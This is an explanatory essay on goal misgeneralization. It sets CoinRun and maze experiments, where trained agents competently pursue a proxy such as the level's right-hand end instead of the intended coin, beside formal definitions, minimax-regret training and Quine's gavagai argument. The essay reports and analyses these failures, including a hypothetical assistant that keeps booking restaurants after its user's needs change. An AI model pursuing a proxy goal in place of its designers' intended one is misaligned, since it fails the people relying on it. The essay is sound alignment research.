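# Goals that coincide in training: is there a fact about which one a network has?

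## The coin experiment and Quine's field linguist

Two goals coincide in an agent's training when pursuing either would produce the same behaviour in every situation the training contains. An artificial agent's designers usually have one of the two in mind, but training rewards behaviour, and behaviour that serves both goals earns the same reward whichever goal we attribute to the agent. If the agent later meets a situation where the goals call for different actions, observers can see which goal its behaviour serves. It is harder to say whether the agent already had one goal and not the other before then, or whether nothing about it yet made either description right. AI safety researchers meet this puzzle in a small video game about a coin, and philosophers of language know a related one from W. V. Quine's story of a linguist, a rabbit and the word "gavagai".

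### The CoinRun experiment

CoinRun is a simple platform game in the style of Sonic. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced it to measure how well agents generalize after training. The agent controls a character that starts at the far left of a level, and a single coin lies at the far right. Fixed and moving obstacles between them kill the character on contact. The level ends when the character dies, when it collects the coin, or after 1,000 time steps. A program generates each level from a number. The same number always gives the same level, and new numbers give as many new levels as needed.

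Agents learn the game by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. After each action the game returns a number, the reward. A training algorithm adjusts the agent's neural network, a mathematical function with many numerical weights, so that the agent collects more reward in future. The function the network computes is the agent's policy, which takes what the agent observes, here the pixels of the screen, and gives the probability of each possible action. The designers intend the agent to reach the coin, but they express this goal only through the reward and do not write it into the policy. What the agent learns also depends on the training distribution, which is the range of situations used in training and how often each occurs. In the original CoinRun, every training level had the coin at the right-hand end.

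Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) used this regularity in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In their version, the coin gives a reward of 10 and everything else gives 0, and in training the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall. After training on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million time steps, the agents competently got past enemies and obstacles to reach the coin. This success fits equally well with an agent that goes to the coin and an agent that goes right. Going right is a proxy goal, which means that it differs from the intended goal but earns the same reward in training.

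The experimenters then built test levels with the coin in a random spot that the character could reach. The networks did no learning on these levels. The agents generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level. This happened across several random seeds, which set the chance elements of a training run, such as the initial weights. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment at DeepMind with a different training algorithm and saw the same behavior. In hand-picked videos on the paper's site, the character still dodges monsters and obstacles, but it heads for the end of the level instead of the coin and stays there until time runs out, with a reward of zero.

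An agent that runs right will hit some coins by accident, so a raw count of coins can mislead. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent in the same way in *CoinRun*, and it got the randomly placed coin in 59.13 percent of 50,000 levels. This is weak evidence of coin-seeking, because a crude policy that switches at random among moving right, jumping right and moving down-right got the coin in 55.50 percent.

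An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes collect it anyway, so the experiment needs a baseline for how often this happens. Langosco and colleagues calculated one by treating the coin as invisible and measuring how often the character would have touched it. Even the agents trained only with the coin at the right-hand end missed it somewhat less often than a policy blind to the coin would have, so the result is a little less clean than short accounts of it suggest.

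Langosco and colleagues leave the gap unexplained. Their agents may have been weakly attracted to the coin. Armstrong and colleagues explain their own gap of 3.63 percentage points without assuming any such attraction. Their trained agent is better than the crude policy at avoiding monsters and lava and at not getting stuck, so it may just survive to bump into more coins. They also watched it jump repeatedly against the right-hand wall while the coin lay in view behind it. Their paper partly advertises a proprietary method owned by Armstrong's company, Aligned AI, so independent evidence is useful. Shah and colleagues provide some. They tested the same agent with the coin visible and invisible, and the average rewards were nearly identical. This is a better comparison because the agent's skill is the same in both conditions, and it suggests that their agent got its coins by running into them.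 But their network had a memory, which the networks of Langosco and colleagues lacked, so the result may not apply to those agents. "Goes right" describes what these agents do in the test levels very well, though possibly not perfectly.

A small change to the training levels can change the outcome. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2 percent of the training levels, the agents went for the coin far more often in the tests. Shah and colleagues let the coin appear anywhere in the rightmost fifth of each training level, and their agent then found coins anywhere. A level with the coin away from the right-hand end is a separating case, a situation in which the two goals require different behaviour. The philosophical puzzle concerns agents whose training contained no separating cases.

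### Goal misgeneralization

Researchers call what happened in the test levels goal misgeneralization, which means that an agent trained with a correct reward competently pursues a goal other than the intended one in new situations. The designers of CoinRun rewarded only the coin, not movement to the right. The agent that runs past the coin therefore scores badly on the reward that trained it, whereas unwanted behaviour caused by a bad reward would score well on that reward.

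Goal misgeneralization differs from ordinary failure because the agent remains competent. Machine learning systems often do badly on inputs unlike those they trained on, usually because they stop acting competently. Langosco and colleagues, in the slides for their conference talk, illustrate this ordinary failure with CoinRun, where a change of contrast corrupts what the agent observes. Shah and colleagues show both kinds of failure in a single agent, which had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When its view was flipped upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When its partner visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed skilfully through the obstacles and scored worse than if it had done nothing, although it could observe the negative reward as it went.

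Langosco and colleagues also give the definition a mathematical form, which rests on a distinction between agents and devices. A device is a policy that maps observations to actions without optimizing anything. Write τ for a trajectory, the path that a policy traces through its environment. Let A(τ) be the probability of that path on the assumption that some goal produced it, averaged over a range of candidate reward functions R, each with its prior weight:

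A(τ) = Σ P(τ | R) · P(R), summed over all R.

Let D(τ) be the corresponding average over devices. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if it fails in the new environment, meaning its reward there is low, and the failure is goal-directed, meaning A(τ) is greater than D(τ) on average over the paths it traces there.

They tested this on artificial paths through a grid of 20 by 20 squares. Some paths went straight to the square where the goal used to be, as a misgeneralizing agent would. Their average negative log probability (lower means more probable) was 14.1 on the agent assumption and 30 on the device assumption, and the formula gave a 0.9999 probability that they were goal-directed. Other paths wandered at random until they reached a memorized route. For these the figures were 72 and 69, and the probability of goal-directedness was 0.0674. The formula therefore classified these clear cases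 correctly, but the experimenters say it is intractable in large environments. In CoinRun they inferred the goal from the agent's behavior.

Shah and colleagues use a broader definition that does not depend on reinforcement learning. They call a model's behaviour consistent with a goal if one can view it as performing the corresponding task well in the given setting. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the model is capable of the intended task in the test setting, but its behaviour there is consistent with some other goal and not with the intended one. Under their definition, several goals may be consistent with the same behaviour in a given setting, and the model need not contain any internal representation of a goal. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives a more recent, formal definition that also requires capability on the new distribution and pursuit of the wrong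 goal there.

All of these definitions apply to the agent once it is in the new situation. By these definitions, the CoinRun agent pursued the right-hand end in the test levels. But they do not settle what it was pursuing during training, in levels where the coin was at the right-hand end.

### The linguist and the rabbit

Quine, an American philosopher, told the story of the field linguist in *Word and Object* (1960). A linguist sets out to translate the language of a people with whom no outsider has had contact. The linguist has no interpreter, dictionary or related language to consult, and can rely only on what happens around the speakers and what they then say and do. A rabbit scurries by, a speaker says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "Rabbit", or "Lo, a rabbit", as a first guess.

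Waiting for people to volunteer the word is a slow and inconclusive way to test the guess, so the linguist asks "Gavagai?" in many situations and records whether the speaker assents or dissents. To do this, the linguist must first find out which local words mean yes and no. Quine suggests repeating the speaker's own remarks to him and noting which word he answers with. The linguist then finds that the speaker assents to "Gavagai?" in just the situations where an English speaker would assent to "Rabbit?", and dissents in the others.

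"Gavagai" could be the local word for rabbits, but other translations fit the speaker's pattern of assent equally well. The word could apply to rabbit stages, which are brief temporal segments of a rabbit's life. Anyone who sees a rabbit also sees a rabbit stage, so the speaker would assent on exactly the same occasions. The same is true if the word applies to undetached rabbit parts, such as ears and legs that are still attached to the rabbit. Quine's other candidates include the single scattered object made up of all the rabbits in the world, and rabbithood, the abstract property that every rabbit shares.

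Pointing does not help, because a finger pointed at a rabbit also points at a stage of the rabbit and at a part of it. *Word learning under infinite uncertainty* (2014) reads Quine as worried less about the number of possible meanings than about the fact that some of them always apply to the same stimuli, so pointing can never distinguish them. The linguist could try asking whether this gavagai is the same one as that, but would first need to know which local expression means "the same", and the translation of that expression is also open to rival readings. Quine concluded that there is no fact about which translation of the word is correct, which is a much stronger claim than that the linguist lacks evidence. *Concept Alignment* (2024) retells the argument to question whether AI systems' fluency in English is enough to show that they mean by a word what people mean by it.

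Comparisons between the story and machine learning sometimes treat the machine as the linguist. *What Is It That You Don't Understand?* (2026) does so because a deep learning system in training, like the linguist, has to settle on one interpretation of examples that permit several. The comparison relevant to the coin experiment reverses these roles, with the experimenter as the linguist and the agent as the speaker. The levels are the occasions for a query, and the agent's movements are its assent and dissent. An experimenter who watches a hundred thousand levels with the coin at the right-hand end and writes down "pursues the coin" is in something like the position of the linguist who writes down "Rabbit".

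### One question and four answers

People who work on such agents tend to talk as if there were a fact to discover. A forum post, *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, notes that different goals are compatible with an agent's good behaviour in training, and asks which of them the agent might have adopted. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) asks a more cautious question, which is how to predict an agent's behaviour in unfamiliar situations from its training history and its behaviour in familiar ones. A good answer would be useful whatever one thought about goals, but it would not by itself show that the agent had a particular goal all along.

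A CoinRun agent has finished training, and its weights are fixed. In every level it has played, the coin was at the right-hand end. Before it plays a level with the coin somewhere else, is there already a fact about whether it pursues the coin or the right-hand end, one and not the other?

Quine's story raises a doubt about indeterminacy, the possibility that no fact makes one hypothesis true rather than another. This differs from what philosophers call underdetermination, in which the evidence so far fits several hypotheses, at most one of which may be true. Everyone in the debate can agree that the agent's goal is at least underdetermined for someone who has seen only the training levels, since the behaviour there doesn't show which description is right. A person who thinks the goal is merely hidden will want better instruments, while one who thinks it is indeterminate will not expect them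 to settle the question.

There are four ways to answer which goal the agent had during training. The first is that it was already pursuing the right-hand end if it would have gone there in a level that separated that end from the coin, even if nobody ever built such a level. The second is that its goal is whichever of the two the network represents internally and uses to select actions. The third is that its goal is the feature of the training levels that reward and inductive bias (whatever leads a learner to one generalization rather than another when the data fit both) shaped the policy to follow. The fourth is that, contrary to what the other three assume, there is no fact about which goal the agent has until a level separates them.

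## What it is for two goals to coincide in training

One can check whether a level separates two goals by comparing the best ways of acting in it under each. This requires a definition of a goal that makes "best" exact. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) treats a goal as a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to every step an agent could take. This determines which behaviour is best under each goal, and whether two goals coincide depends only on that. The definition cannot settle which goal an agent has, because it leaves out whatever goes on inside the agent.

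### Separating levels, defined

Let θ denote a level, π a policy and R a goal. The return V(π, θ, R) is the expected total reward from following π in θ under R. A reward with t steps before it is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. A policy is optimal for R in θ if no other policy has a higher return there, and Opt(R, θ) is the set of these optimal policies.

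Now let R be the intended goal and R′ a proxy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call a level non-distinguishing if

Opt(R′, θ) ⊆ Opt(R, θ).

In words, every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the intended goal. An agent that pursues the proxy perfectly loses no reward in such a level, so training there gives no signal against pursuing the proxy.

In a distinguishing level, some policy that is optimal for the proxy does badly by the intended goal. A constant C, zero or greater, fixes how badly. The level is C-distinguishing if Opt(R′, θ) contains a policy π with

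V(π, θ, R) < (the highest return any policy has in θ under R) − C.

The paper's full name for this is "possibly proxy C-distinguishing". The word "possibly" is there because one such policy is enough, and other policies that are optimal for the proxy may serve the intended goal well. If C is 0, every level is either distinguishing or non-distinguishing, but if C is larger, a level can be neither, because pursuing the proxy there does somewhat worse on the intended goal but never by more than C.

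The two goals play different roles in these definitions, and swapping them can change how a level is classified. Abdel Sadek and colleagues made the definitions asymmetric deliberately, because they want to know whether training discourages the proxy, not whether it discourages the intended goal. Coincidence, however, is symmetric. Two goals coincide in a level if exactly the same policies are optimal for both, and they coincide on a range of levels if they coincide in every level of the range.

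### A corridor with a coin

One example is a corridor of eleven cells, numbered 0 to 10. The agent starts in cell 5, and at each step it moves one cell left or right or stays where it is. The discount factor is 0.9 and the level never ends. The intended goal gives a reward of 1 when the agent first reaches the coin, and the proxy gives a reward of 1 when it first reaches cell 10. The agent can see where the coin is and knows which cells it has visited. A first arrival on step d is worth 0.9^(d−1), the formula that Abdel Sadek and colleagues use for the best return in their mazes.

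If the coin is in cell 10, an agent pursuing either goal walks right and arrives on its fifth step. Its return is 0.9^4, or 0.656, under either reward. The same policies are optimal for both goals, so the goals coincide.

If the coin is in cell 2, a coin-seeker walks left, arrives on its third step and earns 0.9^2, or 0.81. A right-mover walks to cell 10, stays there and earns nothing from the coin. This level is C-distinguishing for every C below 0.81. The definition needs the word "possibly" because an agent could also touch cell 10 first and then walk back to the coin, arriving on its thirteenth step. That policy does as well by the proxy as staying in cell 10, but it earns 0.28 by the intended goal.

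The asymmetry is clear when the coin is in cell 8. The right-mover collects it on the way to cell 10 and earns the full 0.81, so the level is non-distinguishing and gives no signal against the proxy. But a coin-seeker has nothing more to gain after cell 8 and may stop there, short of the right-mover's goal at the right-hand end. An observer who saw an agent stop in cell 8 would learn that it was not a right-mover, even though both agents earn the same reward for the coin.

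| Where the coin is | Return of the coin-seeker | Return of the right-mover |
|---|---|---|
| Cell 10 | 0.656 | 0.656 |
| Cell 8 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Cell 2 | 0.81 | 0 |
| Cell 10 in 98% of levels, cell 2 in 2% | 0.659 | 0.643 |

In the last row the two goals no longer coincide on the training distribution, because one level in fifty separates them. The right-mover's expected return is still only 0.0162 (0.02 × 0.81) lower than the coin-seeker's, a difference of about 2.5 percent.

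### Three ranges of coincidence

A claim that two goals coincide is incomplete without the range of situations over which they do. Shah and colleagues define goals relative to a setting, so they note that a system's behaviour does not reveal a unique goal. Three ranges matter when asking which goal an agent has.

The narrowest range over which goals can coincide is the training distribution. In CoinRun, the goals of reaching the coin, the right-hand end of the level and the wall beside the coin coincide on the training distribution but not beyond it. Shah and colleagues imagine an AI system that learns to arrange a woman's social meetings at a time when she always meets her friends in restaurants. Booking restaurants and booking whatever she prefers require the same actions until a pandemic begins and she wants video calls. Nobody may have noticed that training included only restaurant meetings.

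Two goals can also coincide over a wider range, which is every situation the agent could ever meet. If the program that builds the corridor could only put the coin in cell 10, reaching the coin and reaching cell 10 would coincide in every level the agent could meet, although anyone could still describe a level that separates them. The agent's senses matter too. An agent that sees only pixels cannot tell a coin from a perfect visual copy, so "get the coin" and "get the thing that looks like a coin" cannot lead it to act differently, even where an outsider would score the results differently.

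At the widest, two goals coincide in every possible environment. For example, doubling every reward doubles the return of every policy without changing their ranking, so the same behaviour is best under both the original and the doubled reward in every environment. A goal about rabbits and a goal about undetached rabbit parts also seem to coincide this widely.

Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh (2016) drew a related distinction in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of working out an agent's reward function from its behaviour. As Langosco and colleagues summarize it, the behaviour can fail to determine the reward function in two ways. Under experimental unidentifiability, the observed behaviour is optimal for several reward functions that would call for different behaviour in some other situation. Under representational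 unidentifiability, the reward functions differ only by a transformation, such as rescaling, that preserves the relative returns of all policies, so no further situation would distinguish them. Langosco and colleagues connect goal misgeneralization with experimental unidentifiability. Goal misgeneralization can arise when the agent only encounters situations that distinguish its goal from the intended one after training.

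A worked example by Shah and colleagues contains both. A program learns to book flights for a user called Alice from two of her past choices. It scores each flight by a weighted sum of its cost, its number of stops and whether it flies at night, and searches for weights under which the flights Alice chose score highest. Her real weights are −1, −5 and −3, so she dislikes cost, stops and night flights. The program happens to settle on 1, −5 and 2.

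| Flight | Cost | Stops | At night | Score with Alice's weights | Score with the learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, taken | 7 | 0 | Yes | −10 | 9 |
| First choice, refused | 4 | 1 | Yes | −12 | 1 |
| First choice, refused | 8 | 1 | No | −13 | 3 |
| Second choice, taken | 8 | 0 | Yes | −11 | 10 |
| Second choice, refused | 5 | 1 | Yes | −13 | 2 |
| Second choice, refused | 7 | 1 | No | −12 | 2 |

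Both sets of weights pick the flights that Alice took, because every flight she refused had a stop. But the learned weights favor expensive night flights. A choice between a cheap daytime flight and an expensive night flight, both nonstop, would reveal the difference, so this is experimental unidentifiability. It would be representational unidentifiability if the program had instead learned −2, −10 and −6, double Alice's weights, because it would then choose as she does from every possible list.

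Two goals fall on the experimental side of the distinction if some conceivable environment would separate them, even if the agent could never encounter such a case. In practice, they may be as hard to tell apart as a reward and the same reward multiplied by two.

### Reward functions that no behaviour can separate

It is natural to think of a doubled reward as the same goal in different units. Reward shaping produces pairs of reward functions that look much less alike. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied extra rewards that designers add to guide an agent while it learns. Choose any function Φ that gives each state of the environment a number, its potential. Then add to the reward for each step from a state s to a state s′ the amount

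γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over a whole path through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted extra rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + [γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)] + …

The terms cancel except for −Φ(s₀) and one at the far end of the path. If the potentials are bounded, that last term shrinks to zero as the path gets longer. In a level that ends, the designer sets the potential of the final state to zero. The extra rewards therefore change the return of every policy by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent starts. The order of the policies stays the same, whatever the layout of the environment.

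If the potential of each cell in the corridor is its number divided by 10, the agent now gets a small reward of 0.04 for stepping right from cell 5 and a penalty of 0.14 for stepping left. With the coin in cell 2, the gap between the coin-seeker's return and the right-mover's is still 0.81, as it was before the extra rewards, although someone who read only those two numbers might conclude that the designer wanted movement to the right. The coin-seeker that stops at the coin gets 0.81 − 0.5, or 0.31. The right-mover gets 0 − 0.5, or −0.5, because it gets a penalty of 0.1 for every step it spends in cell 10, and these penalties outweigh what it gained on the way.

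The result holds only if the agent discounts future rewards by the same γ that appears in the formula. It also covers only returns, so two agents that are still learning may behave differently under the two rewards. Designers use shaping to change how fast an agent learns. If the agents have finished learning and act optimally, their behavior could not reveal, in any environment, which of the two rewards they pursue.

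The plain and the shaped reward may not be two goals at all. If a goal is a ranking of policies, they are the same goal written in two ways. Optimal behaviour could neither support nor refute the claim that an agent values steps to the right for their own sake as well as the coin, with the amounts balanced so that its behaviour never shows it. The coin and the right-hand end are a different case, because whether they coincide depends on where the designers put the coin.

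### Goals that nearly coincide

In the mixed corridor, where 2 percent of levels have the coin in cell 2, the coin-seeker does better than the right-mover, so perfect training would find the coin-seeker. Real training is only approximately successful, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues ask when an agent that pursues the proxy could survive it.

They consider a change from training to deployment, the later use of the trained agent. In training, a proportion α of the levels are C-distinguishing and the rest are non-distinguishing. In deployment, a larger proportion, β, are C-distinguishing. The case that worries them most has α close to 0 and β close to 1. They scale the rewards so that every return lies between 0 and 1, and they model imperfect training as a process that may return any policy whose expected return is within ε of the best.

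Their first theorem covers ordinary training, which aims to maximize expected return on a fixed distribution of levels. If α ≤ ε, at least one policy that such training may produce is optimal for the proxy in deployment, but its intended return there is more than β × C below the best possible.

The proof constructs a policy that pursues the proxy in every level and, in each distinguishing level, does so in one of the ways that serve the intended goal badly. By definition, this policy loses nothing in the other levels. It can lose at most 1 in a distinguishing level, since returns lie between 0 and 1, and these levels come up with probability α. Its expected loss in training is therefore at most α, which is within the margin. In the corridor, α is 0.02 and the right-mover's loss is 0.0162, so training that is accurate to within 0.02 may return the right-mover. If every level in deployment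 has the coin in cell 2, the right-mover loses 0.81.

When α is zero, the condition holds even for perfect training. The reward then never favours the intended goal over the proxy, however long training goes on. When α is small but positive, the reward favours the intended goal, but the signal may be too weak for training to pick up.

### Minimax regret

As a remedy, Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose to stop averaging over a fixed distribution of levels. They measure a policy by its regret in a level, which is the difference between the best possible return there and the return the policy gets. In the corridor, the right-mover's regret is 0 when the coin is in cell 10 and 0.81 when it is in cell 2. The goal of minimax regret training is to find the policy whose expected regret is smallest on the distribution of levels that is worst for that policy. An opponent who picked the levels after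 seeing the right-mover would always put the coin in cell 2, raising the expected regret from 0.0162 to 0.81, fifty times as much.

They prove in their second theorem that every policy within ε of the minimax optimum is also within ε of the best intended return in deployment, whatever the mixture of levels there. This is because the policy in their main setting can observe which level it is in, so a single policy can be optimal in every level, and the lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that has regret of at most ε on any distribution of levels. They also prove the converse, that a policy within ε of the best on every possible distribution must be an approximate minimax regret policy.

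The guarantee requires that training have access to separating levels and that the reward be correct in them. It also assumes that the opponent finds the worst distribution, though it weakens only in proportion to how far the opponent falls short. If the agent cannot observe everything about the level, every policy may incur some regret, and the bound becomes looser. Minimax regret widens the range of levels that training tests, but it does not determine whether an agent has the intended goal or a rival that differs from it only outside that range. An agent pursuing either goal would serve the intended one in every level that training can reach.

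Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three grid worlds of 13 by 13 squares, based on games that Langosco and colleagues built. In one, a mouse gets a reward for reaching cheese that is usually in the top left corner. In another, the cheese is usually on a dish, and touching the dish ends the level. In the third, the mouse gets a reward for opening chests and needs a key for each. Keys are usually scarce, so collecting as many as possible is a good proxy for opening chests. They varied the proportion of levels that separate the two goals from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, and also tested 0 and 100 percent for comparison.

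With ordinary training, the agents pursued the proxy in the corner and key games until about 10 percent of training levels separated the goals. In the dish game, 1 percent was enough to prevent the agents from pursuing the proxy. The experimenters also checked that the agents weren't simply incompetent. The agents still did well in levels that did not separate the goals, and they scored highly by the proxy in levels that did.

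To approximate minimax regret, the experimenters used algorithms that store the levels where the agent's estimated regret is highest and train the agent on them again. In the corner game, all of these methods led agents to the cheese when 1 percent of levels separated the goals, and some worked at lower proportions. The most flexible algorithm also makes altered copies of the stored levels. When the experimenters gave it the exact regret, computed by solving each level, it worked in all three games at every proportion above zero. With no separating levels, it worked only in a variant whose alterations could create them.

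Outside such small games, researchers usually can't solve each level, so they have to estimate regret, for instance from the best return the agent has ever had in that level. In the key game, these estimates were misleading because agents seldom get a high return in the separating levels by luck, and the algorithm that copies and alters levels did worse than ordinary training. When the experimenters selected levels for low return rather than high regret, the cheese was out of reach in about 80 percent of the stored levels in the corner game, and the agents failed to learn even the ordinary levels.

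### How much separation agents have needed

These figures seem to conflict with the CoinRun result, where placing the coin at random in only 2 percent of training levels made agents far more likely to pursue it. A randomly placed coin often lies where an agent that simply moves right will run into it, so fewer than 2 percent of training levels penalized going right, which makes the contrast sharper. Abdel Sadek and colleagues say that randomizing 2 percent of levels prevented goal misgeneralization. Langosco and colleagues make the slightly weaker claim that it greatly improved generalization and that more randomization helped further.

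These results are consistent with the theorem about ordinary training, which establishes only that the set of policies imperfect training may return includes one that pursues the proxy. The same set also contains policies that pursue the coin, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues say they do not model inductive bias, which affects which policy a learner finds. Training found a coin-seeking policy in the game where 2 percent was enough, but it can also end up with a policy that pursues the proxy, as in the experiment where ordinary training still failed just below 10 percent.

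The condition α ≤ ε is also sufficient but not necessary for the proxy to survive. In the corridor, when α is 0.02 and training is accurate to within 0.017, the condition is not met, but the right-mover's loss of 0.0162 is still within the margin. The margin represents how far a particular training run falls short. Nobody chooses it, and it changes with the length of training and the difficulty of the game.

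Further tests in the dish game fit this reading. When 0.1 percent of levels separated the goals, ordinary training gradually stopped producing agents that went for the dish once it continued past 200 million steps. At lower proportions, it still did worse than most of the regret-based methods after 1,500 million steps. The results also depended on how visible the proxy, the dish, was in the agent's input. This input consists of several grids, called channels, each marking where some kind of object is. In the main experiments, six channels marked the dish and only one marked the cheese. With one channel for each, ordinary training worked fairly well even when separating levels were rare, but with more channels for the dish it became much more likely to fail. There is therefore no reason to expect a threshold such as 1 percent or 10 percent, found for one game and one way of presenting it,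 to hold for another.

It matters how far apart levels put the two goals, as well as how often they separate them. Shah and colleagues averaged their results over ten random seeds and found that coins spread over the rightmost fifth of the level were enough. Their program placed coins at intervals of a tenth of the level's length. If it chose evenly among the three possible positions, about two in three training levels had the coin short of the end, though never by more than a fifth of the level's length.

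In the mazes of Langosco and colleagues, separating the two goals slightly did not stop agents from heading for the corner. They put the cheese at random inside a region in the upper right corner and made the region larger from one training run to the next. As the region grew, agents got better at finding cheese anywhere in the maze, but they kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large. A mouse that heads for the corner when the cheese is nearby needs only a few extra steps to correct its path, so the habit reduces its reward only slightly.

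Armstrong and colleagues had their agent continue learning in CoinRun levels with randomly placed coins, but gave it no reward or other information about whether it was scoring. It then got the coin in 71.70 percent of new levels, almost 13 percentage points more than their standard agent. An agent can learn from unrewarded levels that the coin is not always at the right-hand end, but not which of the two the designers meant it to reach, so something in the proprietary method must have favoured the coin.

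When two goals nearly coincide in training, an agent can also end up with a goal between them. Shah and colleagues built a grid world in which an agent earns rewards for apples and needs shields against monsters. Monsters are almost always present in training episodes of 25 steps, so always preferring shields does nearly as well as preferring them only when there is danger. The agent does eat some apples and is never rewarded for a shield, so its training contains the information that would distinguish the two goals. When it ran for 200 steps, by which time the monsters were often gone, it collected more shields and fewer apples than an agent trained on 200-step episodes. But it did not ignore apples entirely, and Shah and colleagues place its goal in the middle of a spectrum. An agent trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly as intended.

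Abdel Sadek and colleagues found something similar when they tested trained agents in one maze, keeping the walls and starting square fixed and moving the cheese through 122 positions. Many agents reached the cheese in some positions and missed it in others, including some trained with the better methods. "Pursues the cheese" describes such an agent accurately for only some positions. A more complicated goal, such as reaching the cheese when it is near the corner and reaching the corner otherwise, may fit the agent's behavior in all of them. If the cheese is always near the corner in training, this goal coincides with pursuing the cheese, although such training does distinguish pursuing the cheese from pursuing the corner.

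## How far the coin case matches Quine's argument

In CoinRun, experimenters could move the coin and see which of the two goals the agent's behaviour served. A linguist has no such way to tell whether a word refers to rabbits or to undetached rabbit parts, so Quine's conclusion may not carry over to the agent. That depends on how he reached it, especially on what he counted as evidence.

### Quine's argument, step by step

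Quine's first premise, in *Word and Object* (1960), is that people learn language from cues that everyone can observe, so the evidence for a translation lies in how speakers are disposed to respond to what they see, hear and feel. He makes this evidence precise by defining the stimulus meaning of a sentence, for one speaker at one time, as a pair of classes. One contains every stimulation that would prompt the speaker to assent to the sentence, and the other contains every stimulation that would prompt dissent.

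A stimulation is a pattern of light reaching the eyes over a short period, along with whatever reaches the other senses, so a perfect counterfeit rabbit would give the same stimulation as a real one. A stimulation prompts assent only if the speaker would dissent if asked before it and assent if asked again just after it. This condition excludes irrelevant stimulations. For example, a speaker who knows that someone is away tracking a giraffe will assent all day to a sentence saying so, whatever is in front of him.

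The second premise is that conflicting translations can fit all of these dispositions. Quine has no quarrel with translating the whole sentence "Gavagai" as "There's a rabbit". He regards this as a genuine hypothesis, because the two sentences either have roughly the same stimulus meaning or they don't. His doubt concerns the word inside the sentence, which the linguist can translate only after guessing which local construction expresses sameness. Quine calls such guesses analytical hypotheses. The linguist can choose between two sets of them:

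| | First manual | Second manual |
|---|---|---|
| The word "gavagai" | rabbit | rabbit stage |
| The construction for sameness | is the same as | is a stage of the same animal as |
| Question about one rabbit, seen at dawn and at noon | Is this the same rabbit as that? | Is this a stage of the same animal as that? |
| Speaker's answer | Yes | Yes |
| Answer to the same question about two rabbits | No | No |

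A linguist who uses the first manual will conclude from these answers that gavagais are rabbits, while one who uses the second will conclude that they are rabbit stages. Quine expects that further adjustments, to plurals and pronouns for example, could keep both manuals consistent with everything speakers would ever say. He does not construct two complete manuals to prove it, explaining that each known language has come down to us through a single system of translation and that a rival system would require doing all the work again.

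His third premise is that nothing beyond these dispositions determines what the word refers to. Linguists do prefer some manuals to others. For instance, they expect a short word to stand for a whole animal and a longer phrase to stand for a part of one. Quine accepts this as a working rule but denies that it is a law about speakers. He also rules out appeals to the speaker's nervous system, because he is studying the usage that a community teaches its members, and people with the same usage may have quite different nervous systems. If one bilingual person's nerves connect "gavagai" with "rabbit", another's could connect it differently even though the two speak both languages identically.

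Quine concludes from these premises that a linguist choosing between "rabbit" and "rabbit stage" has no "objective matter to be right or wrong about". Without the third premise, the argument shows only that speakers' dispositions don't determine the reference, and something else still might.

Quine later developed the argument in two directions. In "Ontological Relativity" (1968) he used proxy functions, which replace every object a language is about with a different one. For example, a proxy function could replace each rabbit with the set whose only member is that rabbit. "Is white" would then apply to a set if its only member is white. If every other predicate were adjusted in the same way, every true sentence would stay true and every false one false.

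Two years later, in *On the Reasons for Indeterminacy of Translation* (1970), he complained that the gavagai example "has figured too centrally" in discussions of his view. He wrote that the real ground is "broader and deeper". Several theories of physics could fit all possible observations, so translating a foreign physicist's observation sentences may leave open which of these theories the physicist holds. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* calls this the argument from above, and it calls the argument about rabbits and rabbit parts the argument from below. A CoinRun agent has no sentences and no theory of physics, so the argument from below is the closer comparison.

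### A level that nobody has built

Quine's evidence includes responses that speakers never make, because he defines stimulus meaning by what would prompt assent, including stimulations that never occur. He points out that "unicorn" and "goblin" differ in stimulus meaning. Though there are no unicorns or goblins, some sights would prompt a speaker to assent to one word and not the other.

Quine's best example involves a coin. The American Indian nickel had an Indian's head on one side and a buffalo on the other, so "Indian nickel" and "buffalo nickel" applied to the same coins. Quine imagines a novice and an expert who both believe this. If they examined a doctored coin with the Indian's head on the front and something other than a buffalo on the back, the novice might conclude that there are two kinds of Indian nickel, while the expert would conclude that the coin was a fake. The two expressions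 have the same stimulus meaning for the expert but differ for the novice "even as of now", although he has never seen such a coin and never will.

The novice is in the same position as an agent trained with the coin always at the right-hand end. A level with the coin in the middle corresponds to the doctored nickel. If the agent would run past that coin to the wall, then by Quine's own standard "pursues the coin" and "pursues the right-hand end" already differ as descriptions of it, whether or not anybody builds the level. The example also shows how wide Quine's range of situations is, since he includes every stimulation of limited length, whether or not it ever occurs. For the agent, this corresponds to every possible sequence of screens, including those the game's program cannot produce.

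A test might also change the disposition it is supposed to reveal. Quine distinguishes the stimulation that activates a disposition from whatever instilled it, though he allows that a stimulation may also help to instil a new one. This is a practical difficulty with people, because a speaker may start using a word differently after an odd question about it. In the CoinRun tests the weights stayed fixed, so an agent would have exactly the same policy after a hundred separating levels as before.

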